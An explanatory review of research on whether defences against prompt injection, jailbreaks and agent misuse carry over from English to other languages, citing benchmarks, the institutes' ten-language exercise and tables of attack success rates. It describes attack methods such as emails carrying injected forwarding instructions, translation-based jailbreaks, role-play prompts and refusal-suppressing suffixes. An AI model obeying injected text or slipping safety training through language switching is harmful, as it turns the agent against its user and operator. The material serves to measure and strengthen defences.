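# Do defences against prompt injection and agent misuse hold in languages other than English?

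## Agents, injected instructions and where language comes in

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as email, a browser, files or payments. The model itself only produces text, but the software around it executes some of that text as commands, which can send an email or transfer money. Much of an agent's work involves outside material such as incoming mail, web pages and shared documents. Anyone who can write to those sources can try to insert their own instructions, and an agent that follows them acts against the person using it. Security researchers have called this prompt injection since 2022.

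Developers have built and tested agents' defences against prompt injection and harmful user requests mostly in English. People also use agents in Hindi, Arabic and Korean, and attackers can write in any language. Whether the defences still work is hard to ask precisely, because an agent takes in text from several sources at once and each source can be in a different language.

### How an agent works

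Consider an assistant with access to a mailbox and a folder of documents. Its user asks it, in Hindi, to summarise this morning's inbox.

Before she types anything, the model's prompt already holds text. Part of it is the system instructions, in which the company that runs the assistant (the operator) sets out what the assistant is for and what it should not do. The rest describes the tools. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*, define a tool by its name, a description of what it does and its parameters. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, put the documentation of every available tool into the agent's prompt. The inbox assistant might have four: one lists messages, one opens a message, one searches the folder and one sends mail. The run then goes like this:

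1. The model receives the system instructions, the tool descriptions and the Hindi request. It outputs a tool call, which consists of the name of the listing tool and today's date as its parameter.
2. The software executes the call, gets back twelve emails and appends them to the prompt.
3. The model receives everything again, now with twelve emails at the end, and outputs either another tool call or a final answer.

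Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the model produces an answer. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines an agent as software that runs this loop, repeatedly prompting a model, acting on its outputs and feeding the results into the next prompt.

Now suppose a stranger sent one of the twelve emails, and it contains an instruction to forward the documents in the folder to an outside address. The user has not read this email. After step 2, the stranger's instruction is in the same prompt as her request. The model might next write a summary in Hindi, or it might search the folder and then call the mail tool with the stranger's address filled in. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) counts this kind of theft as successful only if the agent both fetches the data and sends it.

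Nothing in the input format stops a model from following injected instructions. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that the model receives system instructions, requests, emails and its own earlier output as one stream of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Markers divide the stream into roles such as system, user and tool, each with its own level of authority. System instructions outrank the user's, and the model should treat tool output as information, never as commands. But the model only learns to respect the markers; no mechanism enforces them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases, where developers can fix the commands in advance so that anything a visitor types is treated as data. Language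 models have no equivalent because they only predict the next token from the text so far, and David C thinks there may never be a complete fix.

Ye and colleagues also trained small classifiers on a model's internal activations to recognise which role's markers enclosed a piece of text. When text in the style of a user appeared inside tool markers, the classifiers mostly labelled it as user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) rose from 2% where this confusion was weakest to 70% where it was strongest.

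If models work out who is speaking partly from how the text sounds, language could be another cue. An English command in the mailbox of someone who writes in Hindi might sound less like her and more like the operator, whose instructions are probably in English. This is an extrapolation from the mechanism, but it gives some reason not to assume that English results will hold in other languages, or that any difference will go in a predictable direction.

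### Jailbreaks, misuse requests and prompt injections

People mix up the names of three common attacks. Asking who the attacker is and whose rules the attack breaks helps tell them apart.

A **jailbreak** is a prompt that a user writes to get a model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse. NIST lists techniques including role-play, telling the model not to refuse, unusual encodings, and translating the prompt into a less common language. Translation alone can work because the model learned to understand the language in general training, but its safety training may never have covered it.

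A **misuse request** is a user's own request that the agent do something harmful. It breaks the developer's rules but need not involve a trick. In one test task from *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), the user asks the agent to find a passport forger on the dark web and email an order. An agent that complies contacts the forger, whereas a chatbot would only produce text. *AgentHarm* found that many leading models of the time complied with a large number of misuse requests without any jailbreak.

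A **prompt injection** is an instruction that an attacker places in text a model processes to make the model do what the attacker wants. It is *direct* when the instruction is in the user's message and works against the operator's system instructions. It is *indirect* when the instruction arrives through a tool, for example in a web page or an email, so that an outsider overrides the user's wishes.

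All of these can happen in the same mailbox. If the user asks the assistant to send her contacts a fake notice from their bank, she is making a misuse request. If it refuses and she tries again by wrapping the request in a role-play story, she is attempting a jailbreak. If she types instructions meant to override the operator's and unlock a tool meant only for administrators, she is attempting a direct injection. The stranger's email is an indirect injection, and the user is its victim.

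Not everyone defines these terms this way. The developer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people use "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking, and accused an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, of the same mistake. The 2025 edition uses a broader heading, "direct prompting attack", for everything that comes from the user. Zhang and colleagues call an injection direct if someone manipulates the user's prompt, so the attacker need not be the user. A success rate for "direct injection" should therefore be reported with the definition used.

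The role of language in an attack depends mostly on how many people wrote the prompt. A jailbreak or misuse request usually comes from one person, who chooses the language. An indirect injection combines text from at least two people in one prompt, who may write in different languages.

### The places where language can vary

In the inbox example there are five:

- the system instructions, which an operator may write once in English for all its markets;
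- the task, here the request for a summary;
- the surrounding data, meaning the eleven innocent emails;
- the injected instruction in the twelfth;
- the tool names and descriptions, where the names at least tend to stay in English because the software has to match them exactly.

With only English and Hindi to choose from, that already makes 32 combinations, and 31 of them contain some Hindi. Someone could describe several of them as "a non-English attack":

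| Set-up | System instructions and tools | Task | Other emails | Injected instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translated request | English | Hindi | English | English |
| Translated injection | English | English | English | Hindi |
| English injection in a Hindi mailbox | English | Hindi | Hindi | English |
| Hindi mailbox throughout | English | Hindi | Hindi | Hindi |
| Fully Hindi product | Hindi | Hindi | Hindi | Hindi |

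Translating the injection and translating the user's request test different things. An attacker might write an injection in Hindi to get past a filter that works mainly in English. A user writes in Hindi because she speaks it, and the test is whether the model still separates her instructions from the injected ones. A defence could do well on one test and badly on the other.

Published work uses both arrangements. In *MAPS*, Hofman, Brokman and colleagues (2025) translated the user's side of four agent test sets into eleven languages and left the tools and environment in English. They argue that this matches how companies deploy agents today and lets them attribute any difference to the language of the request. In the inbox example, this would mean a Hindi request and an English mailbox. That is plausible in an Indian office, but not for someone who does all her correspondence in Hindi, and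 Hofman and colleagues acknowledge that fully localised environments could bring further problems. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the other arrangement in its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). It uses "multilingual prompt injection" to mean non-English instructions inside documents, web pages or tool outputs, where screening built around English misses them.

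Sometimes the set-up is unclear even within one paper. Hofman and colleagues write that they preserved the adversarial prompts in their security test set exactly, but in their discussion they attribute the security failures to direct translations of English jailbreak prompts. Testing an English attack next to a Hindi request is a different experiment from testing a Hindi attack, and readers need to know which one produced the number.

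The Frontier Model Forum treats code-switching and transliteration each as a distinct pattern. Code-switching combines two or more languages in one prompt, and transliteration writes a language in another script, such as Hindi in Latin letters. A model may understand transliterated text even when a filter that matches patterns in the usual script misses it.

High-resource languages, such as English, Chinese and Spanish, have plenty of text available for training, while low-resource languages, such as Zulu and Telugu, have little. Studies separate the two differently. Some go by a language's share of text on the web, some by how much labelled data exists, and some give no criterion. The Frontier Model Forum's brief uses both terms without defining them. Hofman and colleagues call Amharic and Uyghur "extremely low-resource", which implies that there are degrees. The number of speakers is a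 poor guide, since Telugu has tens of millions. Hindi can count as either high- or low-resource depending on the study, and two papers about "low-resource languages" may have no language in common.

### The defences and the English test sets

The defences against all this fall into five rough families:

- **Text filters** check text before the agent acts on it; many are guard classifiers, separate and usually small models that label text as an attack or as harmless.
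- **Translation before processing** turns incoming text into English, so that a model or filter with mostly English training has familiar material to work on.
- **Training** changes the model itself, using examples in which the right response is to refuse a harmful request or to ignore a command inside a tool result.
- **Written instructions** in the prompt tell the model to treat outside text as data, often with marks around that text to show where it starts and stops.
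- **Limits on tools** restrict what the agent may do whatever it has read, for example by blocking mail to unknown addresses until the user confirms.

David C argues that designers should assume some injections will succeed and put most weight on limiting the damage, because filters, training and marks around data all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. Translation differs from the other defences in the list because NIST includes it among attack techniques, not mitigations. It is an obvious defence only when the concern is languages other than English.

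To test whether defences work on agents, researchers tend to use the same few test sets, all originally in English. *AgentDojo*, from Debenedetti and colleagues, simulates office work, Slack, travel booking and banking, and combines 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 cases of indirect injection. *InjecAgent*, from Zhan and colleagues, pairs each of 17 user requests with each of 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. Each case starts when the poisoned tool result arrives and tests what the agent does next. *Agent Security Bench*, from Zhang and colleagues, covers ten scenarios and more than 400 tools, with attacks through the user's prompt, tool results, the agent's memory and the system instructions. *AgentHarm*, from Andriushchenko and colleagues, covers misuse requests, with 110 harmful tasks (440 with variants) in eleven categories, including fraud and terrorism.

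Researchers have since translated some of these benchmarks, but the English originals are still in everyday use. *StepGuard* (2026) describes evaluations on both AgentDojo and AgentHarm. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 combinations of user task and injection in AgentDojo, so the set has grown.

How easily a test set can be adapted to another language depends partly on how it scores attacks. AgentDojo runs fixed checks on the state of the mailbox or bank account afterwards, and these detect an email to a stranger's address equally well whether its text is in English or Hindi. AgentHarm also relies mostly on fixed checks, but it uses an LLM judge (a language model that assesses whether an attack succeeded) for narrow questions such as whether a phishing email is plausible. If the agent writes that email in Telugu, the score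 also depends on how well the judge handles Telugu.

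## What it means for a defence to carry over to another language

A company that sells the inbox assistant in India might announce that its protection against prompt injection works in Hindi. It could mean any of these:

- With the protection switched off, the model is as safe in Hindi as in English.
- The protection removes the same share of attacks in Hindi as in English.
- With everything switched on, the whole system is as safe in Hindi as in English.

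Claims about the model, the defence and the whole system are different, and researchers can easily test one and report another. For example, a model may resist Hindi attacks well even though its filter can't process Hindi, or a filter may work equally well in English and Hindi while the model it protects is much easier to fool in Hindi.

### The transfer gap

To find out whether a defence carries over, run the same attacks twice in each language, once with the defence off and once with it on. Let U(L) be the attack success rate in language L without the defence, and D(L) the rate with it. The share of successful attacks that the defence removes is

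R(L) = 1 − D(L) / U(L)

and the transfer gap is

gap(L) = R(English) − R(L).

Suppose a filter cuts attack success from 30% to 1.5% in English and from 20% to 8% in another language, L (invented numbers). It removes 95% of successful attacks in English and 60% in L, so the gap between the two is 35 percentage points. A gap of zero means the defence carries over fully, and a negative gap means it works better in L than in English.

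Comparing the drops directly, 28.5 points in English against 12 in L, can make a defence seem to transfer badly to a language where few attacks succeed without it. If only 10% succeed, even a perfect defence lowers the rate by just 10 points. Comparing shares avoids this, but shares become unstable when few attacks succeed without the defence. If two of 40 attacks succeed without the defence and one succeeds with it, the claim that it "removes half" depends on a single attack.

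Either way, the calculation needs both U and D, and many studies report only one of them. The Frontier Model Forum says it is unclear whether weaker safety outside English comes from the model, the classifiers companies put around it, or both. It therefore recommends testing the model and the deployed product separately, which amounts to measuring U and D. Measuring U is harder when the defence is trained into the model, because it requires a version without that training, which outsiders often can't get.

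### Several defences in a row

An injected instruction usually has to get past more than one obstacle. With a filter, a model and limits on tools, the attack success rate is

success in L = (1 − share the filter catches) × (share of the rest that the model follows) × (share of those that the tool limits let through).

Here is the same invented example, with no tool limits:

| | English | Language L |
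| --- | --- | --- |
| Filter catches | 95% | 60% |
| Model follows, of the rest | 30% | 20% |
| Tool limits let through | 100% | 100% |
| Attack succeeds | 1.5% | 8% |

Out of 1,000 English attacks, 50 reach the model and 15 succeed. Out of 1,000 attacks in L, 400 reach the model and 80 succeed. The model resists a larger share of the attacks that reach it in L (80%, compared with 70% in English), but over five times as many attacks succeed against the system as a whole. Testing only the model would miss this and make L look safer.

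Some models are safer outside English. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 configurations of commercial chat models in ten languages, and 22 of the configurations failed most often in English.

The second factor in the formula must be measured on attacks that got past the filter. If one team measures the filter and another measures the model on all attacks, multiplying their results assumes that the attacks the filter misses are as effective against the model as the ones it catches. A garbled translation may get past the filter because it no longer reads like an attack, and then fail on the model for the same reason. Conversely, an attacker who keeps rewriting a prompt until it gets past both layers will succeed more often than the product of the two results suggests. Running attacks through the complete system avoids the assumption.

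Adding a limit on tool use that lets through one attack in ten, whatever its language, lowers the totals to 0.15% and 0.8%. The ratio between the languages stays the same, but the user is much safer in both.

### The attacker may choose the language

Suppose a system lets through 1.5% of attacks in each of nine languages and 30% in a tenth. An attacker who knows the tenth is weaker can use it and succeed 30% of the time, even though the average across all ten languages is only 4.35%.

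Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two attack success rates are comparable only if the underlying quantities they estimate are comparable. They use the analogy of a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. The same mismatch arises in jailbreak research when one study allows a single attempt per goal and another picks the best of several. An attacker who can switch languages also gets extra attempts. If an attack succeeds 10% of the time in each of ten languages and the outcomes are independent, an attacker who tries all ten succeeds at least once about 65% of the time. Real outcomes are probably correlated, since a request that fails in Korean will often fail in Malay too, so 65% is probably too high.

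Someone planting an indirect injection controls only the language of the injection, so it makes sense to hold the victim's language fixed and look for the injection language in which the defence performs worst. An average weighted by users is still a reasonable measure of how well the product protects a typical customer from attacks in that customer's own language.

Reporting the worst language can mislead, because the worst of ten noisy results will look bad by chance even if the defence works equally well in every language. If the true attack success rate is 10% in all ten languages and each gets 40 attempts, the highest measured rate will typically be around 17%. Anyone who singles out a worst language should test it again on fresh attacks.

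No one can test all 7,000 languages thoroughly. The Frontier Model Forum suggests full evaluation for a set of priority languages, basic evaluation for more, and a safety floor for low-resource ones. It recommends broader coverage for jailbreaks and other adversarial testing, because an attacker can use a language that few ordinary customers use.

### False alarms

To carry over to another language, a defence has to stop attacks in that language and still let legitimate messages through. A filter that blocked every message in Telugu would catch every Telugu attack, and its transfer gap would look excellent, but the assistant would be useless for Telugu email.

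A filter can come to behave this way through ordinary training. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on a guard classifier from the company Astroware AI, warns that false associations can arise when developers treat other languages as a kind of attack technique. If Chinese appears in the training data only in translated attacks, the classifier can learn that Chinese text is suspicious and may flag a harmless question in Chinese about the weather in Beijing. To prevent this, the developers included both harmful and harmless examples in all 46 of the classifier's languages.

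An overall false-alarm rate can hide a much higher rate in one language. Suppose a company handles 9,500 harmless English emails and 500 harmless Telugu ones a day. If its filter wrongly flags 1% of the English emails and 30% of the Telugu ones, the overall rate is only about 2.5%. Telugu users would still lose so much legitimate mail that the operator would be under pressure to switch the filter off for them. An evaluation should therefore report both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate for each language.

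### The institutes' ten-language exercise

AI institutes and government offices in eight countries and the European Union made the largest official attempt so far to compare the safety of chat models across languages. They did the work in the months before February 2025, with Singapore and Japan leading the multilingual part. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

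The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), and labelled them Model A and Model B in the results without saying which was which. The languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The English test set had 699 prompts: 251 on jailbreaking, 148 on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Some prompts were harmless. People and translation software translated the set into more than 6,000 new prompts, which native speakers checked. The tests in Cantonese and Farsi used only part of the set.

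Singapore ran the prompts, and a third language model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Each institute then had people review the answers in its own languages. Where these reviewers disagreed with the LLM judge, their verdict counted.

On average, 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable. Most languages, including Mandarin and Japanese as well as Kiswahili, scored slightly below English, and all were within roughly 10 to 15% of it. In most languages, protection of intellectual property was strongest and resistance to jailbreaking was weakest, especially outside English. On privacy, English trailed instead, scoring about 8% below the best other language for Model A and about 14% below it for Model B.

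The "jailbreaking" category actually consisted of direct prompt injections, in which the text sets up a rule, such as keeping a password secret, and then tries to get the model to break it. The national teams reported these differences:

| Language | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Japanese | Injections succeeded 63.7% of the time against 26.3% in English for one model, and 33% against 23% for the other |
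| Korean | 98 injections worked only in Korean and 29 only in English |
| French | About 1 point from English on average, but 8 to 10 points worse on injections and 6 to 8 points better on one set of privacy prompts |
| Mandarin | The two models handled 65% and 67% of injections acceptably |
| Kiswahili | About half of injections handled acceptably by at least one model; the models differed by up to 31 points across harm categories |
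| Malay | Models often acknowledged an instruction to ignore earlier instructions, then answered anyway |
| Farsi | 21 answers were unacceptable where the English one was acceptable, out of 496 compared; no injections tested |
| Cantonese | No significant difference in how often answers were unacceptable; no injections tested |
| Telugu | Inconsistent; many answers were harmless only because they had nothing to do with the question |

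The Japanese and Korean results are hard to dismiss as noise. They also show how little an average can reveal, since a reader who saw only the French average would conclude that language makes almost no difference.

The exercise provides only limited evidence, though, on whether defences carry over. It tested each model as released and didn't compare results with a defence on and off, so it bears on the claim about the model but can't be used to measure a transfer gap. The testers also put the system instructions and the attack into one message, so the models lacked the markers that normally separate an operator's text from a user's. Neither model had tools to misuse, but a later exercise by the same institutes tested agents.

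A claim that a model was tested in Japanese needs qualification, because the model may have answered in English. One model did so in 62% of cases on one of the Japanese test sets, and one gave English answers to over 75% of the Telugu prompts.

### Errors in the measurements

A faulty translation can turn an attack into a harmless request. One prompt in the institutes' exercise was about forging someone's handwriting in English, but only about copying it in Malay. Zhang, Patel and colleagues had native speakers rate 945 translated prompts in Chinese, Thai and Bengali from *MultiJail*, a widely used set of harmful requests, and 11% had noticeable problems or worse. In one severe case, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". They used a statistical model to separate a prompt's general difficulty from its extra difficulty in a particular language, and translation quality explained only about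 1% of the variation in that extra difficulty. Bad translations seem to produce a few extreme results without changing the general pattern much, at least in a set translated by people. The risk is greater for an injection that has to name an exact address or file.

In the institutes' exercise, the LLM judge and the human reviewers disagreed in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. The rate was 5% or less in the other four languages. Injections caused the most disagreement in every non-English language where the institutes tested them. The judge often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. In Farsi, it missed refusals unless they came at the start. In one French case, the model revealed a password while saying that it would not, and the judge recorded the attack as failed.

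The Japanese team published detailed counts for 400 crime, privacy and intellectual-property prompts. For one model, the judge marked 41 answers as unacceptable and the humans marked 81. For the other, the judge marked 11 and the humans marked 30, so the judge missed nearly two thirds of the failures. The judge and the humans still agreed on acceptability in 90% and 95% of cases, because most answers were acceptable and both marked them that way. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns about this effect and recommends measures that correct for chance, such as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On the Japanese counts, kappa works out at about 0.62 for the first model and 0.52 for the second.

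Newer studies report closer agreement between model judges and people. Zhang, Patel and colleagues found a kappa of 0.80 to 0.83 between GPT-5.2 and human raters, and *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports 0.84 for Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 for Marathi on safe-or-unsafe verdicts. The institutes had chosen their judge partly for its cost, and their disagreement rates probably overstate the problem with current judges. But Zhang, Patel and colleagues checked only 30 answers per language, and their raters relied on Google Translate for all languages except English, Chinese, Thai and Bengali. Other studies check their judges less. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes one that relied on a judge's 85% agreement with people in English and compared none of the judge's Arabic verdicts with a human's.

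A biased judge distorts some comparisons more than others. If it misses half of all successful attacks in L, U(L) and D(L) are both measured at half their true value, but the share removed is still correct. The claims about the model and the system compare raw rates between languages, so they would be wrong by a factor of two. The share removed is correct only if the judge misses the same fraction of attacks with the defence on and off, and doesn't count harmless answers as attacks. Fixed checks like AgentDojo's avoid much of this bias.

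A model that doesn't understand an attack can't carry it out, so its failure can look like safety. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), a small model, Llama-3-8B, answered harmful requests in Swahili, and a judge rated 88 answers safe, 129 unsafe and 94 invalid. The unsafe rate is 41% if the invalid answers are counted as harmless and 59% if they are left out. No English answers were invalid, so the choice made no difference there. Stronger models have less of this problem. When Zhang, Patel and colleagues checked the Grok family, which had looked safer in low-resource languages, only 2.2% of answers reflected incomprehension, and English remained the least safe language.

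Agents have more ways to fail. One might understand an injected instruction but call the wrong tool, or search for a Hindi file name in English and find nothing. Suppose an agent completes 90% of ordinary tasks in English and 45% in L, and injections succeed 18% of the time in English and 9% in L. The agent looks twice as safe in L, but dividing the injection success rate by the task completion rate gives 20% in both languages. This adjustment is crude, because the attacker's task may be easier than the user's. Still, an attack success rate in L is hard to interpret without the success rate on harmless tasks, and an apparent safety advantage may disappear when the next model is better at the language.

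Small samples make pass rates imprecise. If an agent passes 28 of 40 tasks, its pass rate is 70%, with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 40), or about 7 points. The usual 95% interval is about 14 points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 84%. For the difference between two languages with 40 separate tasks each, the margin grows to about 20 points. Narrowing a single rate to 5 points either way takes around 320 tasks.

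Forty tasks is a realistic number. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes the cybersecurity part of the same 2025 exercise, in which testers ran 40 tasks in English and Korean with ten attempts at each, for 800 runs in total. Repeated attempts reduce the effect of chance on each task's result, but they don't make the 40 tasks more representative. Comparing the same tasks across languages helps more, because the hard tasks are then hard in both languages. Repetition matters most in low-resource languages, where Zhang, Patel and colleagues found that models' answers varied more between attempts. The institutes' multilingual results came from a single run per language, after trial runs in English, Japanese and Mandarin had given consistent totals.

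The Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief recommends that native speakers write the tests and the attacks, and that developers validate LLM judges separately in each language. It also recommends reporting results by language, dialect or script, type of harm and method of attack, along with how much the raters disagreed, and never as one aggregate score. The Forum wants more tests of agents using tools, and tests that vary language, cultural context and fluency together. It wrote the brief for weapons and cyber risks, but most of these recommendations apply equally to an inbox assistant. They do not cover false alarms on harmless text.

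## Jailbreaks of chat models in many languages

Most of the evidence on how well safety training works across languages comes from chat models without tools. The basic test is to send the model a harmful request in another language and see whether it answers. In 2023 two teams tried this with GPT-4 and found that translation alone was sometimes enough to get past its safety training.

### The two studies from 2023

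Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, an English test set, into twelve languages with Google Translate. They translated GPT-4's answers back into English, and people sorted them by whether the model had complied, refused or given an unclear answer.

| Language | Went along | Refused | Unclear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
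| English | 0.96% | 99.04% | 0% |
| Zulu | 53.08% | 17.12% | 29.80% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 43.08% | 45.19% | 11.73% |
| Hmong | 28.85% | 4.62% | 66.53% |
| Guarani | 15.96% | 18.27% | 65.77% |
| Any of these four low-resource languages | 79.04% | 20.96% | |

In this study, 79% of requests jailbroke GPT-4 in at least one of four low-resource languages. The most successful single language, Zulu, reached 53%. People often quote the 79% without mentioning that it combines four attempts. It is the right figure for an attacker willing to try all four languages, but a poor measure of how well the model's training worked in any one of them.

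Attacks in the four languages also tended to succeed on different requests. If the same requests had succeeded in every language, combining the languages would have added nothing to Zulu's 53%, but if the outcomes had been independent, the combined rate would have been about 84%. The actual rate was 79%, so each new language gave the attacker something close to an independent attempt. Part of the reason may be that many attacks failed because GPT-4 misunderstood the request, not because it refused. It refused fewer than 5% of the Hmong requests, but two thirds of its answers were unclear, and often it just identified the language or translated the request.

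Translation into four mid-resource languages had a combined success rate of 22%, compared with 11% for four high-resource languages. AIM, a popular English role-play jailbreak, succeeded 56% of the time, about as often as plain translation into Zulu.

In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) distinguished two ways a model can come to give unsafe answers. In the "unintentional" case, someone writes in her own language and gets an answer that the model would have withheld in English. In the "intentional" case, an attacker combines a translated request with a jailbreak. Some of the requests were questions about self-harm, where the person at risk is the one asking, so the word "unintentional" can fit even though all the requests were harmful.

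The team built MultiJail for this, with 315 requests that native speakers translated into nine languages. For the intentional case they put the English text of AIM in front of each request. They tested GPT-4 and the GPT-3.5 model then behind ChatGPT:

| Unsafe answers | ChatGPT, plain | GPT-4, plain | ChatGPT, with AIM | GPT-4, with AIM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0.63% | 0.95% | 72.06% | 28.25% |
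| Average of nine other languages | 10.19% | 5.96% | 80.92% | 40.71% |
| Any of the nine | 44.76% | 27.30% | 99.37% | 79.05% |

(GPT-4's 79.05% is almost identical to the figure from Yong and colleagues, but this is a coincidence. It comes from different prompts, with a jailbreak added.)

Plain requests in low-resource languages were about three times as likely to get unsafe answers as those in high-resource languages. Bengali had the highest rate of unsafe answers, at 28% for ChatGPT and 13% for GPT-4. Yong and colleagues, who had classed Bengali as mid-resource, also measured 13% for GPT-4. When the AIM jailbreak was added to the prompt, the resource level made little difference.

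Deng and colleagues then translated AIM itself into the language of each request, and ChatGPT's average rate fell from 81% to 59%, with the largest drops in low-resource languages. The researchers suspected that the model no longer fully understood the jailbreak. If so, weak language skills can protect a model from complicated attacks while exposing it to simple ones.

### Crafted jailbreaks in ten languages

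The most systematic test of that idea came in November 2025. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, ran AdvBench and 200 requests from HarmBench, a more varied test set, on six models in ten languages. They sent each request plainly and then with two jailbreaks:

- The **logic attack** rewrites the request as a formal logical expression and presents it as an exercise in semantics. Only the names inside the expression are in the other language.
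- The **prompt-based attack** adds rules that forbid the usual openings of a refusal, plus a suffix optimised to make the answer start with agreement. The version they used had been optimised for GPT-4o.

By then, translating a harmful request into another language had nearly stopped working as a jailbreak on OpenAI's models. On AdvBench, GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 0.8% of the Bengali requests and to none in Swahili or Telugu. Some of the improvement since 2023 may be specific to AdvBench, because it had been public for two years and developers could have trained on it. But GPT-4o's rates of unsafe answers on HarmBench were also low, at 4% in English and 8% in Bengali, its worst language.

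The table gives HarmBench results for English and for the average of the three low-resource languages, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu:

| Model | Plain: English | Plain: low-resource | Logic: English | Logic: low-resource | Prompt-based: English | Prompt-based: low-resource |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 4.0% | 5.8% | 61.0% | 59.8% | 15.0% | 52.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0% | 3.3% | 6.0% | 14.7% | 0% | 25.5% |
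| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5% | 40.2% | 66.5% | 43.2% | 47.5% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 49.7% | 74.0% | 37.5% | 94.5% | 71.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.0% | 30.2% | 59.5% | 38.5% | 99.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11.5% | 36.3% | 80.0% | 27.2% | 99.0% | 72.0% |

Atil and colleagues conclude that high-resource languages are safer with plain requests but more vulnerable to crafted jailbreaks. When they ranked the languages across all six models, English was the safest with plain requests and the least safe under the logic attack. Telugu was the third least safe with plain requests and the safest under both jailbreaks.

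That ranking gives each model equal weight, and four of the six are open models. The reversal is clear in the three smallest, but Llama 70B shows it only for the logic attack. On GPT-4o, the logic attack worked equally well in English and the low-resource languages, while the prompt-based attack worked more than three times as often in the low-resource languages. Claude Sonnet 4 was safer in English under both jailbreaks. So the headline finding seems to apply to small open models, and the results for the two commercial models don't support it.

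The prompt-based attack failed in all 200 English attempts against Sonnet 4, but it succeeded in 8% of attempts in Arabic, 14.5% in Spanish, 30.5% in German, 44% in Turkish, 45% in Chinese and 47.5% in Swahili. Results on AdvBench were similar, with success rates of 0.2% in English and just over 50% in Turkish, Chinese and Swahili. Anyone who had tested this attack only in English would have concluded that the model was immune. Resource level would also have been a poor guide to where the model was weak, because the attack worked nearly as often in Chinese, a high-resource language, as in Swahili, a low-resource one.

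Success rates for a single language call for some caution because they often changed a lot when the team replaced the names in the logical expressions with synonyms. Some differences between languages may therefore come from the choice of words. GPT-4o judged the answers, including its own. Native speakers labelled 100 answers in each language except Swahili, for which the team had not found a native speaker.

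### Defences against the same jailbreaks

Atil and colleagues also ran the attacks with a defence switched on, which makes it possible to calculate a transfer gap. The defence, "self-verification", is an added prompt that encourages the model to check its own answer for harm. For GPT-4o on HarmBench, the published reductions imply these rates:

| Language | Prompt-based: off → on | Share removed | Logic: off → on | Share removed |
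| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 15% → 0.5% | 97% | 61% → 20% | 67% |
| German | 30.5% → 2% | 93% | 58% → 3.5% | 94% |
| Bengali | 82% → 25% | 70% | 63% → 15.5% | 75% |
| Swahili | 37.5% → 3.5% | 91% | 62% → 13.5% | 78% |
| Telugu | 38.5% → 3% | 92% | 54.5% → 9.5% | 83% |

The transfer gap against the prompt-based attack is 27 percentage points for Bengali but only about 5 for Telugu. The gap against the logic attack is negative in all four languages shown. Even for one defence on one model, whether the defence carries over to Bengali depends on the attack.

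On Sonnet 4, self-verification eliminated at least 94% of successful prompt-based attacks in every language except English, where none had succeeded without it. In Swahili, the success rate fell from 47.5% to zero. Self-verification can therefore protect a system in a language where the model's own training is weak.

The smaller models did much worse with self-verification, which removed only 1.5% of successful prompt-based attacks on Qwen 7B in English and 41% in Telugu. Sometimes it made models less safe. The success rate of the prompt-based attack on Llama 70B in English rose from 47.5% to 84.5%, and the number of unsafe answers Qwen 7B gave to plain AdvBench requests in English rose from 3 to 48. Across all models and attacks, languages that were less safe without the defence tended to remain less safe with it.

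The other defence was a small classifier that reads the model's answer and blocks it if it looks harmful. The team trained it only on Qwen 7B's answers to plain requests. The best versions had F1 scores of 0.87 to 0.89 on jailbroken answers. F1 combines the share of harmful answers caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and has a maximum of 1. On other models' answers to plain requests, the best score was only 0.68, and nearly half of the alarms were false. Against the prompt-based attack, the classifiers did better in Telugu, Bengali and Swahili than in the other languages.

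### Single prompts and conversations in four African languages

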